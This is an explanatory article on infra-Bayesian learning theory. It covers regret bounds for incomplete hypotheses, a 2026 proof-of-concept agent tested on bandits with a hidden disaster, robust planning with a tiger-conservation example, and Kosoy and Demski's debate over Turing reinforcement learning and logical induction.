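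For example, suppose a safe has 1,000 possible codes and gives a reward of 1 if the agent enters the right one. The agent's current estimate is that every code fails. However the agent chooses, it tries at least one code with a probability of at most 1/1,000. If that code is the right one, the agent will almost certainly neither open the safe nor learn anything. When ε² is 0.001, the coefficient is therefore at least 0.999. If the agent can also look at a card that shows the code, a small probability of looking is enough to tell the hypotheses apart, and the coefficient is close to zero.

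Appel and Kosoy make three changes to handle hypotheses that are sets of distributions. First, they replace the distance with a one-way distance, which is zero if every distribution in the estimate also belongs to the hypothesis. A coin with a 50% chance of heads fits the hypothesis "between 40% and 70%", so tossing it will never refute that hypothesis. Second, they calculate the agent's expected reward from the estimate instead of the hypothesis's worst case, because the real environment may give more reward than that. Third, they replace the strict cut-off at ε² with a gradual one. A hypothesis with a squared distance of 2ε², for example, can still count with half its weight.

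Their main theorem concerns an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions. In each round, it obtains an estimate M̄, draws an action from the distribution that minimises the coefficient, and drops hypotheses that no longer fit the estimates well enough. Its regret is at most

2T × (coefficient at ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total squared distance between the estimates and any true hypothesis, α limits how much the estimates overstate the agent's rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the first term is proportional to √(βT).

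When hypotheses are incomplete, an estimate can fit a true hypothesis perfectly and still be too optimistic. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm in fact always pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is compatible with this hypothesis, so data that conform to the hypothesis would never count against the estimate.

The solution uses an imaginary betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting. The market has a bettor for each hypothesis and a pessimistic bettor who profits if the market overestimates the agent's rewards. Since no bettor can keep winning, the estimates cannot stay too optimistic for long. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the market keeps β to about 12, and a thousand times as many hypotheses would add only about 7.

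For linear bandits with incomplete hypotheses, the resulting bound is proportional to Z instead of Z². The factors R and 1/S remain, and the proof assumes that the sets of actions and observations are finite, though they can be very large. Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse, that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. Their upper and lower bounds can be far apart. If the coefficient is proportional to √ε, regret could grow at any rate between T^0.5 and T^0.75, ignoring the contribution from estimation.

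### Games against an unknown opponent

In a Markov game, the players' joint actions determine their rewards and how the state of the game changes. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that sees the state and its own reward but not its opponents' actions. For example, a shop may see its own weekly sales but not its rivals' discounts. Even with unlimited data, such an agent cannot learn how each combination of actions affects the game.

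Tian and colleagues use as their benchmark the minimax value, the most the agent could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the game. Regret against an incomplete hypothesis uses the same kind of benchmark, with Murphy as the opponent. Tian and colleagues justify their choice by proving that a more ambitious benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight, can be unattainable.

The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. The agent chooses between two actions at each of H steps and gets the high reward only if every choice is right. The opponent scrambles the states at random, so the agent can't tell from what it sees whether its choices so far are right. For 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and the agent needs on the order of a million episodes before its average regret against the best combination can become small. But the opponent could also withhold the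 reward, so the minimax value is low, and an agent that never finds the combination can still have low regret against that value.

The V-ol algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value, with a bonus for states it has rarely visited. Within each state, it chooses actions with weights that fall exponentially with their estimated losses, much like Exp3. It doesn't track the opponents' actions, so its regret doesn't depend on how many actions they have. With five opponents who have ten actions each, a method that tracks joint actions would have to handle 100,000 combinations. Over K episodes, V-ol's regret grows as K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and each step takes little computation.

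Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round in which the agent chooses a whole policy. An incomplete hypothesis then gives a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward for each state and action. Their bound is proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, which is better in the long run, but it grows much faster with the number of states S, as S^1.5 instead of S^(1/3). If we put the rewards on the same scale and ignore constants and logarithmic factors, their bound becomes lower only after about S⁷ × A episodes, where A is the number of actions. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million episodes.

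An agent that competes with the minimax value can still take advantage of a weak opponent. If the opponent always follows the same strategy, the environment also satisfies a complete hypothesis that leaves the opponent no choices. An agent with low regret under that hypothesis does nearly as well as the best reply to the opponent's strategy.

### Lives without restarts

All the bounds above assume that each round or episode starts afresh. If past actions have lasting effects, a bandit algorithm treats these effects as part of Murphy's behaviour and cannot plan for them. Like Exp3, it can keep the fisherman's lake depleted and still have low regret, because its regret is measured only against the catch that a depleted lake guarantees.

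To do better, the agent needs hypotheses about how the lake recovers. Such hypotheses are learnable even in a single unbroken life if they have finitely many hidden states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. This result shows only that average regret shrinks to zero as the agent's life gets longer, and doesn't give a rate like the ones for bandits and episodes.

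Traps are just as harmful here as in ordinary learning theory, because a class of incomplete hypotheses can still include the two heaven-and-hell environments.

### How much computation learning takes

The 2024 and 2025 results concern how many rounds the agent needs, not how long it has to compute in each round. IUCB has to search all the remaining hypotheses for the most optimistic one, and Estimations to Decisions has to solve a similarly difficult optimisation problem.

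Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) identifies a special case in which an agent can learn efficiently. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is a linear function of both the arm and the outcome, and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. Over T rounds, regret then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and computing time grows only as a fixed power of T and the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

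The paper first explains a simpler algorithm whose regret grows as T^(2/3). IUCB starts with every hypothesis and rules some out, while this algorithm starts by considering almost no outcomes possible and adds outcomes as it sees them. It describes the possible combinations of arm and average outcome with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. In each block of rounds, it plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. For a million rounds, it uses 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each. Outcomes that Murphy could produce but never does stay outside the ellipsoid, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

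This partly answers a question that Kosoy left open in 2024. For games with an unknown opponent, Appel and Kosoy still do not know whether any efficient algorithm has regret proportional to √T.

### Good luck that no hypothesis explains

Low regret is a weak guarantee when the world is more favorable than the agent's hypotheses require. Suppose an agent loses 10 whenever it sees a 1 and nothing when it sees a 0. It also chooses between action X, which adds no loss, and action Y, which adds a loss of 1. Its actions don't affect what it sees, so Y is always worse than X. Suppose its policy is nevertheless to play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to switch permanently to X at the first exception.

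If all the agent's hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias that isn't too extreme, the foolish policy has very low regret. Under a fair coin, for example, it wastes only about 2 in total, because the alternating pattern soon breaks. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it wastes 1 in every round.

An incomplete hypothesis that leaves all observations open doesn't rule out the foolish policy either. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can show a 1 every time, so the agent loses 10 per round whatever it does. In the alternating world, the foolish policy loses only 6 per round on average, which is below the guaranteed maximum of 10. To rule this policy out, the agent's class has to include a hypothesis that accounts for the good luck, such as "every other observation is 0". Under that hypothesis, the agent can guarantee a loss of at most 5 per round, so a policy that loses 6 has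 a regret of 1 per round.

A hypothesis can rule out waste even if it explains only part of what the agent sees. Suppose the agent sees a 1 exactly when the number of the round is square-free, meaning that it isn't divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so an agent that wastes 1 per round loses about 7.08 on average. If its class includes the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, it can guarantee an average loss of at most 6.67, so it must not keep wasting 1 per round. The weaker hypothesis that every fourth observation is 0 guarantees only 7.5, which is above 7.08 and so doesn't rule out the waste.

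The same problem arises with everyday knowledge. Suppose someone has learned that a hot stove always burns her, but her hypotheses leave everything else open. If enough good things happen to her that none of her hypotheses explain, she can touch the stove again and still do better than her hypotheses guarantee. Low regret alone therefore doesn't rule out touching the stove, though the design of a particular algorithm may. IUCB, for example, follows the best policy of a hypothesis that still looks plausible, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis recommended it.

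Choosing the policy that scores best under a prior can also fail. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of 1,000 zeros in a row if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The promise turns out to be false, and the observations then spell out a bigger promise for round 10,000. If the prior gives a lot of weight to the messages being true and very little to other explanations for them, the agent will keep complying. This can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents.

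The newer results provide rates, and in one special case an efficient algorithm, but they don't solve this problem. They all ensure that the agent does about as well as its most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, but it may still miss opportunities to do better. A richer class of hypotheses raises the guarantee in more environments but takes longer to learn, since even the improved bandit bound grows in proportion to Z. Nobody has yet described a class that is rich enough to prevent such missed opportunities in realistic environments and still small enough for an agent to learn.

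## What happens when an infra-Bayesian agent is built and run?

The regret bounds are theorems, which can be proved without a working agent. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, in a paper accepted at a workshop. The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. In a stateless problem, such as choosing between slot machines, the agent's actions don't affect later rounds.

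### How the agent works

The agent stores its beliefs as a list of affine measures, each with a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. An infradistribution contains infinitely many affine measures, but its lowest value always occurs at a corner of the set, so the agent stores only the corners where the lowest value can occur.

For each arm, the agent also records how many times it has pulled the arm and how many times the arm has produced a reward. These two counts are enough for ordinary Bayesian updating, because the order of the outcomes doesn't matter.

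The designer can combine hypotheses in a weighted mixture or in an unweighted union, where Murphy chooses among them. The agent can use both at once. For example, it can assign ordinary probabilities to how often a machine pays but none to whether someone has rigged it.

In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy in a finite list, which includes some randomised policies. It then draws an action from the policy with the highest value. After seeing the outcome, it updates and rescales its affine measures so that the offsets keep track of excluded branches.

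As a first check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single affine measure, which leaves Murphy nothing to choose. In four problems with two arms, its choices and regret matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly. The agent also chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

### Rewards that nobody can predict

In the next experiment, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change in every round, and an opponent may be choosing them. The agent knows only the two ranges. The first arm guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.3 per round and the second guarantees 0.4, so the agent always takes the second.

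Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of reward probabilities. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the second 40% will always choose the first. If the true probabilities are 30% and 80%, it loses 0.5 per round compared with choosing the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent does worst when the probabilities are 70% and 40%, losing 0.3 per round.

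Few Bayesians would be certain of such an extreme case. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two ranges would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so she would make the same choice as their agent. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't determine, but not that a sensible prior would do worse.

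The agent in this experiment also learns nothing. If the first arm gives a reward 70% of the time for a thousand rounds and the second only 40%, the agent keeps choosing the second. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent could be making the first arm look attractive in order to cut its reward later. But Exp3 protects against such an opponent while giving up much less reward, provided the opponent can't foresee Exp3's random choices. Over 100,000 rounds with two arms, its average reward per round is at most about 0.005 below the better arm's. It is therefore sure of an average of about 0.395, and it would average about 0.695 if the first arm kept giving a reward 70% of the time.

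Regret grows in proportion to time here partly because Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with someone who knows the true probabilities. The agent has zero regret against the benchmark for incomplete hypotheses, which is the reward it can guarantee from the ranges alone. An agent could do better against the true-probability benchmark by choosing the first arm with probability 3/8, which would limit its expected loss to about 0.19 per round. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't do this because it maximises worst-case reward rather than minimising worst-case regret.

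### An arm that may carry a disaster

In the last experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward more often. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes produces a loss of 1,000.

Both kinds of agent use ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more often. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead has an unweighted union of the safe and risky cases, so it always plans for whichever is worse. Some Bayesian agents are greedy, taking the arm with the highest expected reward in the current round, and others use Thompson sampling.

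| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
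| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the dangerous arm. Such a pull would be worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm, so a median regret of 9.6 would correspond to one pull of the dangerous arm. The infra-Bayesian agent and the well-informed Bayesian both need a few rounds to learn which arm gives a reward more often, and then avoid that arm.

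The wrong prior puts almost all its probability on the world being safe, so the Bayesian agent prefers the arm that pays more often. This preference changes only when the disaster happens. With a 1% chance per pull, the disaster takes a median of about 69 pulls to happen, and it happens within 100 pulls 63% of the time. Both numbers are close to the results, where a regret of 609.6 corresponds to between 63 and 64 pulls.

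In a safe world, the better arm earns 0.4 more per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids it in about 99 rounds out of 100, which gives a regret of 39.6. It never finds out that the world is safe, because the arm it keeps pulling behaves the same in both worlds.

The comparison depends almost entirely on the Bayesian's prior. If she assigns probability q to the world being risky, the arm that gives a reward more often has an expected value of 0.7 − 10q, and she avoids it whenever q is above 4%. A Bayesian who considered the two worlds equally likely would therefore start out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues tested priors of 1% and 99%, which lie on opposite sides of this threshold.

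The paper describes the 1% prior as severely misspecified, but that prior still gives the true world a probability above zero. The experiment is therefore realizable, and the Bayesian agent recovers after one disaster. The experiment tests what happens when an agent has the right hypothesis but gives it too little weight. Infra-Bayesianism was designed for the harder case in which none of the agent's complete hypotheses is right.

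Aryal and colleagues call this problem a trap bandit, but an agent that loses 1,000 can still make better choices afterwards. Real traps allow no recovery, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about them. It calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but describes the approach as promising.

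The implementation shows that a program can carry out the infra-Bayesian update and use it to make sensible choices. But the number of hypotheses was small, and Aryal and colleagues have not yet tried continuous states, neural networks or other ways of handling large problems. They say that some of this work has begun, and they give priority to problems in which the agent has to plan several steps ahead.

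### Planning for the worst over many steps

Methods for planning against a worst case over many steps already exist. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows the current state but has only a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. Nature, which plays the same role as Murphy, picks from this set after each action. Appel and Kosoy say their framework is based on these processes.

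An example in *crisp supra decision processes* concerns a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year, conservationists either protect the tigers from poachers or do nothing. If they protect the tigers, the population has a 6% chance of dying out that year. If they do nothing, the chance depends on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, which is hard to measure, and the conservationists know only that the chance is between 8% and 20%.

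Suppose each year of protection counts as a loss of 1 and each year without tigers as a loss of 10. The conservationists can plan backwards from the last year, when protection isn't worthwhile because its benefit would come too late. With two years left, protecting the tigers gives an expected loss of 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.6. Doing nothing gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in the worst case, so they protect the tigers. If they had used the middle of the range, 14%, the expected loss from doing nothing would have been 1.4, and they would have done nothing.

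With three years left, extinction would cost 20, and survival leads to the two-year problem, which costs 1.6. Protection therefore costs 1 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.94 × 1.6, or about 3.7, compared with about 5.3 for doing nothing. In general, the lowest cost that the agent can guarantee from state s at time n is:

C(s, n) = min over actions a of [cost of a in s + max over P in T(s, a) of E_P[C(next state, n + 1)]]

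Here T(s, a) is the credal set for the next state. The calculation is efficient if the agent can quickly find the worst member of each credal set. This is easy when the set is a range of probabilities, because the worst case is always at one end. If the problem goes on forever and later costs count for less, Appel and Kosoy proved that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

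Robust processes are also useful to an agent too small to track every detail. Suppose a full model distinguishes well-connected tigers, with an 8% chance of extinction, from poorly connected ones, with a 20% chance. An agent can treat the two as one state whose chance of extinction lies between 8% and 20%. Any limit on losses it can guarantee with the simpler model also holds in the full one.

A planner for a robust Markov decision process needs to know the credal sets beforehand, while an infra-Bayesian learner can take many such processes as hypotheses and learn which of them hold. The 2026 program does neither, because it has no states and so cannot represent the tigers.

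### Is maximin too pessimistic?

A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction objected that nobody should choose policies by their worst case. The commenter said they might have a stroke within seconds, but that this was no reason to plan every day around it. Another commenter worried that an agent unsure about one fundamental particle would treat the particle as an enemy. If someone analysed the particle's data on an insecure computer, the agent might blow up the laboratory in case the data had taken over the machine.

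Kosoy agreed in her interview with Filan (2021) that the approach is "sort of pessimistic", but the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis and averages over the hypotheses. A hypothesis can include a limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis can plan accordingly. According to a reply on the introduction's page, the agent is pessimistic only about things it cannot learn.

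Suppose an agent gives 95% weight to the hypothesis that a slot machine pays 0.7 on average, and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything can happen, including a meteor that destroys everything. The agent assumes the worst case under each hypothesis, so playing the machine is worth 0 under the second and 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, overall. Every other use of the machine is also worth 0 under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis doesn't affect how the agent plays.

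The meteor does matter if the agent can do something about it. Suppose the agent could spend the day saying goodbye to its friends, which is worth 0.2 whether or not the meteor comes. With the weights above, it still plays the machine, because playing is worth 0.67. With an unweighted union, playing would be worth 0 and the agent would say goodbye instead. The reply therefore depends on weights, and it fails for an agent that puts everything it is unsure about into one unweighted union.

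The agent in the disaster experiment had such a union. Its regret of 39.6 in safe worlds is therefore the result of pessimism without the weights that the reply relies on. Planning further ahead would not have helped, because trying the higher-reward arm even once lowers the worst-case total.

Suppose the agent instead gives a weight w to the hypothesis that the world is safe, and the rest to a broad hypothesis that leaves this open. If it considers only the current round, it pulls the better-paying arm when w is above 96%. If w were 99% and the world were risky, it would pull that arm until the disaster happened, like the Bayesian with the wrong prior. Choosing w poses the same problem as choosing the Bayesian's prior.

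The choice matters much less in a long life. Suppose the agent has 100,000 rounds, already knows which arm gives a reward more often, and considers pulling that arm until a disaster happens, then switching for good. Compared with always avoiding the arm, this plan earns 40,000 more in a safe world. In a risky world, the disaster comes after 100 pulls on average, so the plan loses about 960. The agent will follow the plan if w is above about 2.3%, and if the world is risky, it will lose less than 0.01 per round.

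This supports the reply when the agent lives a long time and can recover from its losses, but a Bayesian who planned equally far ahead would make the same calculation. To distinguish the two approaches, an experiment would need a world that none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describe and an infra-Bayesian agent with several weighted hypotheses, at least one of which is both true and useful.

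## What does an agent gain from being able to run programs?

Infra-Bayesian agents can leave parts of the world undescribed, but the theory assumes that they can work out what their hypotheses imply. Real agents often can't do this in time to act. In 2019, Kosoy suggested connecting a learning agent to a computer, so that it could run programs of its choice and learn from their results as well as from the world.

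### Uncertainty about calculations

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks the reader for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, but nobody knows it, so a sensible person would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 10%. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for it. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* explains that the theory assumes agents are logically omniscient, meaning they immediately see every consequence of their beliefs. Such an agent would give the correct digit a probability of 1 and the others 0.

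Mathematicians also collect evidence for claims they cannot prove. *Logical Uncertainty* (Garriga Alonso, 2019) gives the example of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of those for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution, and an efficient method for any one of them would solve them all. Researchers know many problems of each type and many ways to convert one problem into another, but in 50 years nobody has found a way to convert an NP-complete problem into one in P. Most people would take this as evidence, though not proof, that no such conversion exists.

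A ferry captain is in a similar position if she has the right equations for the tide but hasn't yet calculated how deep the harbour will be at noon.

### A learner with a computer

Kosoy called her proposal Turing reinforcement learning because it connects the learner to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The agent acts on the world, but it can also ask the computer to run any program for a limited time. Its prior includes the fact that computations give consistent answers, so if a program outputs 7 today, the agent expects it to output 7 tomorrow. A designer could build in other facts about how programs behave. But Kosoy did not expect these facts to give the agent anything close to the ability to prove theorems about programs, because the method would then take far too much computation.

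The agent's hypotheses can be incomplete, and they can refer to programs. For example, a hypothesis might be that the depth of the harbour always equals the output of a certain tide program, with the wind and the number of passengers left unspecified. The agent can consider this hypothesis before running the program. At that point it has Knightian uncertainty about both the output and the depth, but the hypothesis links the two, so the agent could learn the depth by running the program.

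The main advantage Kosoy claimed is better use of computing power. The designer of an ordinary learner fixes this use in advance by choosing which hypotheses are in the prior. The earlier learner with 1,000 hypotheses spends a billion operations at every step, whether or not they affect its next decision. An agent with Turing reinforcement learning decides which programs to run and when. With the same billion operations, it could run one tide program a thousand times as demanding as any of those hypotheses. If the depth matters only on the one day in ten when the ferry carries a heavy load, the agent could spread ten billion operations over the days before to predict that day's tide, and ignore the tides on the other days.

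Kosoy expected general regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses to give such an agent better guarantees than an ordinary learner with the same resources. But she called the idea "rather half-baked." The 2019 proposal did not specify a prior or an algorithm, and it contained no regret bound or other theorems.

### Reasoning before observing

Abram Demski, who co-wrote the survey of embedded agency, argued to Kosoy that an agent can learn a lot about a situation by reasoning before it observes it. Kosoy replied with an argument about two programs that always give the same output, one short but slow and the other long but fast.

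Suppose that every morning a stranger shows an agent a chess position with only a few pieces and offers a bet on whether a hidden card reads "yes" or "no". The agent has one minute to decide. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0, and declining pays 0.5. The stranger reveals the card in the evening. The card reads "yes" exactly when White can force a win, which is true of about half the positions. The agent has to discover this rule.

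The slow program finds the answer by trying every possible continuation of the game. The fast program looks it up in a compressed table. The following numbers are invented:

| | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Running time | 10 minutes | 1 second |
| Days needed to learn that it predicts the cards | 310 | 10,010 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule and a prior that favours short programs. The hypothesis that the slow program predicts the cards starts with a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰. Suppose the main rival hypothesis, that the cards are like tosses of a fair coin, starts with a weight close to 1. Each card that matches the program's output doubles the odds in favour of the program, so the odds are even after 300 days and about 1,000 to one after 310. The fast program is 9,700 bits longer, so reaching the same odds takes 9,700 more days, for a total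 of more than 27 years.

The agent can learn the rule even though the program is slow, because it can run the program during the day and compare the result with the card in the evening. But the result comes nine minutes too late for the bet, so after 310 days the agent knows how to find the answer but still has to decline.

However, the agent can use its spare time to make up chess positions and run both programs on them. The hypothesis that the two programs always agree is purely mathematical. It is about as long as the fast program, so the agent needs about 10,010 comparisons to learn it. At ten minutes each, these take about 1,670 hours, or 209 nights of eight hours, so the agent can finish them before the 310 days are over. It then knows that the slow program predicts the cards and that the fast program gives the same answers, so it can win every bet. An agent that had to learn the fast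 program from the cards alone would decline bets for another 9,700 days and earn 4,850 less.

Kosoy thought this argument could be made into a precise requirement. Suppose a true hypothesis has a mathematical part and a physical part. The agent gets "mathematical" samples by running programs and "physical" samples by observing the world. It should be able to learn and use the hypothesis once it has enough samples of each kind for the complexity of the corresponding part. A part is more complex if its prior probability is lower. In the chess example, the agent needs about 10,000 mathematical samples and 300 physical ones, instead of 10,000 physical ones.

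The argument has a serious gap because it leaves out the computation needed to find the fast program. About 10,000 comparisons are enough to distinguish the right program from others of the same length, but there are 2^10,000 candidates, too many for any agent to try one by one. In a later exchange with Demski, Kosoy said that theorists can rule out efficient learning for some large classes of hypotheses, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. Even for ordinary Bayesian agents, efficient algorithms with regret bounds existed only for limited classes, such as Markov decision processes with few states. She hoped that some class in between is small enough to learn efficiently and rich enough to be useful. She thought the existence of such a class was the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning, but she could only speculate about what the class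 looks like.

The agent has also tested the two programs only on a sample of positions and hasn't proved that they agree on all of them. If the stranger switches to a rare type of position that the agent never practised on, the fast program may be wrong there.

### Does learning from thought require logic?

Demski's case for logic starts with why prediction is useful. An agent that needs to get rewards could learn from rewards alone, but predictions give it much more feedback. It can learn a lot about a place by watching, before it has done anything there. Demski argued that reasoning about made-up problems is useful for the same reason. For example, someone who knows the rules of chess can get better by thinking through possible games, so her progress depends more on how long she thinks and less on how many games she has played.

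Chess programs already improve by playing against themselves, but their designers set up this training. Demski wanted the agent to find its own practice problems and judge which resemble its real situation. Kosoy objected that an agent still needs a series of real experiences, or it would never learn the rules of chess. Demski agreed but said these experiences might be enough to learn the rules without being enough to learn to play well. The agent in the chess example is in this position after 310 days if it hasn't used its spare time.

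Kosoy's broader objection was to speculating about what happens inside intelligent agents. She preferred to start from a guarantee that an agent should satisfy, such as a regret bound. The algorithms she used to prove regret bounds make predictions, so she could explain why prediction helps an agent get rewards. She knew of no similar explanation for logic. She expected that using logic to prove facts about programs that take too long to run would be either intractable or unnecessary.

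Demski answered that he had a different use in mind. An agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the best ones to programs it can't. In the chess example, it might practise on positions with four pieces and use what it learns on positions with ten. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit, but thought that Turing reinforcement learning could handle it without formal logic.

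They also discussed agents that can read each other's programs. Demski thought that a single meeting between such agents is much like a repeated game, and Kosoy found a case where the two are very close. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In Kosoy's version, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. The run ends at a random moment and the programs' answers at that moment count, so both programs must always have an answer ready.

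A program can then start with "cooperate", simulate the other program and copy its answers. Two such copiers cooperate throughout and get 3 each. Suppose the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step, and the copier needs ten steps to notice what the other program does. A program that always defects has about a 10% chance of getting 5 before the copier reacts, and otherwise gets 1. It averages about 1.4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Although the players meet only once, each can respond to what the other does by running the other's program.

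In the later exchange, Kosoy asked Demski for a specific problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. By respecting logic, Demski meant giving a probability of 1 to statements that the agent could prove within some limit. Demski said he didn't think he could, and argued instead that logical reasoning is an important part of rationality, so a theory that leaves it out explains less about how a capable agent thinks. This is a good reason to study logical reasoning, but it doesn't show that a designer has to build logic into an agent for the agent to do well.

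### Logical induction

Demski modeled good reasoning about mathematics using logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues had developed. It uses an imaginary betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting, but the bets are on mathematical statements instead of observations. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% on some day, anyone may buy or sell its shares that day for 50 cents. The reasoner satisfies the theory's criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

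Suppose the reasoner looks at a long series of distant digits of π and, for each one, charges 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If about a tenth of these digits turn out to be 7s, each share is worth about 10 cents on average. A trader could keep buying shares at a profit of about 5 cents each, with no limit on the total. To prevent this, the reasoner has to raise its price towards 10 cents, even though it can't yet compute the digits.

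This gives a precise meaning to calling a conjecture probably true, and it requires only a computable reasoner. But according to Arbital, the known algorithm needs a computer with unbounded memory and time, so nobody could use it in practice. The guarantee also concerns the long run. Traders with limited budgets may still make some profit, and the criterion sets no limit on how long the prices take to become reasonable.

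Logical induction might have an efficient approximation for a large class of problems, even though the known algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Finding the neural network that best fits a set of data is also intractable in the worst case, yet the usual training method, which improves a network in small steps, often finds a good one. No similar method for logical induction was known at the time of the discussion.

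Demski accepted that people must reason in some other way, since they estimate the probabilities of mathematical statements without such resources. He still valued logical induction because it defines what it would mean to do this well. He also said it had taught him how to think about partial models of the world. Kosoy said it had also moved her away from pure Bayesianism and towards incomplete hypotheses, but she didn't think logic was the important part. She still held a similar view in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), which develops her proposal into a theory of metacognitive agents. She suggests there that logical induction might be useful in that theory, but leaves some of the main questions open.

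### Beliefs that change without new observations

According to radical probabilism, a rational agent's beliefs can change even if it has observed nothing that would explain the change by Bayes' rule. In Demski's example, someone sleeps on a question and wakes up with a different and firmer opinion, but can't name anything new she has learned. Logical induction allows such changes, because the reasoner's probabilities can change as it thinks for longer.

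Kosoy replied that this kind of change is equivalent to an update on "secret evidence", and that in Turing reinforcement learning the secret evidence comes from computations. Suppose the agent in the chess example has learned what the cards mean but doesn't have the fast program. When it first sees a position, it can't tell which word is on the card. Ten minutes later, the slow program outputs "yes", and the agent becomes almost certain that the card reads "yes". The agent has made an ordinary update on its computer's output, but someone who had recorded only what the agent saw of the world couldn't explain the change.

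Demski agreed that this plausibly deals with logical uncertainty, one of the main reasons for interest in radical probabilism. But he wanted a more general theory that doesn't have to specify where the secret evidence comes from. Logical induction lets beliefs change in many ways, as long as no trader can exploit the changes. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about trades that its environment doesn't offer, since its beliefs matter only because they help it act well. Demski admitted this was a weakness, but he thought arguments about exploitation shouldn't be abandoned because they had led to so many attractive results.

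He then asked whether Turing reinforcement learning could imitate any agent of the kind he had in mind. An agent using it could run a program that works out what the other agent would think, and adopt the hypothesis that this program is right. Kosoy was fairly sure that this covers every case, though she gave no proof. She added that an agent with only such opaque hypotheses would need very many observations and a great deal of computation, so she suggested using opaque programs as components of more explicit hypotheses. The imitation shows at most that her framework is general enough, because an agent that relied on it might learn far too slowly.

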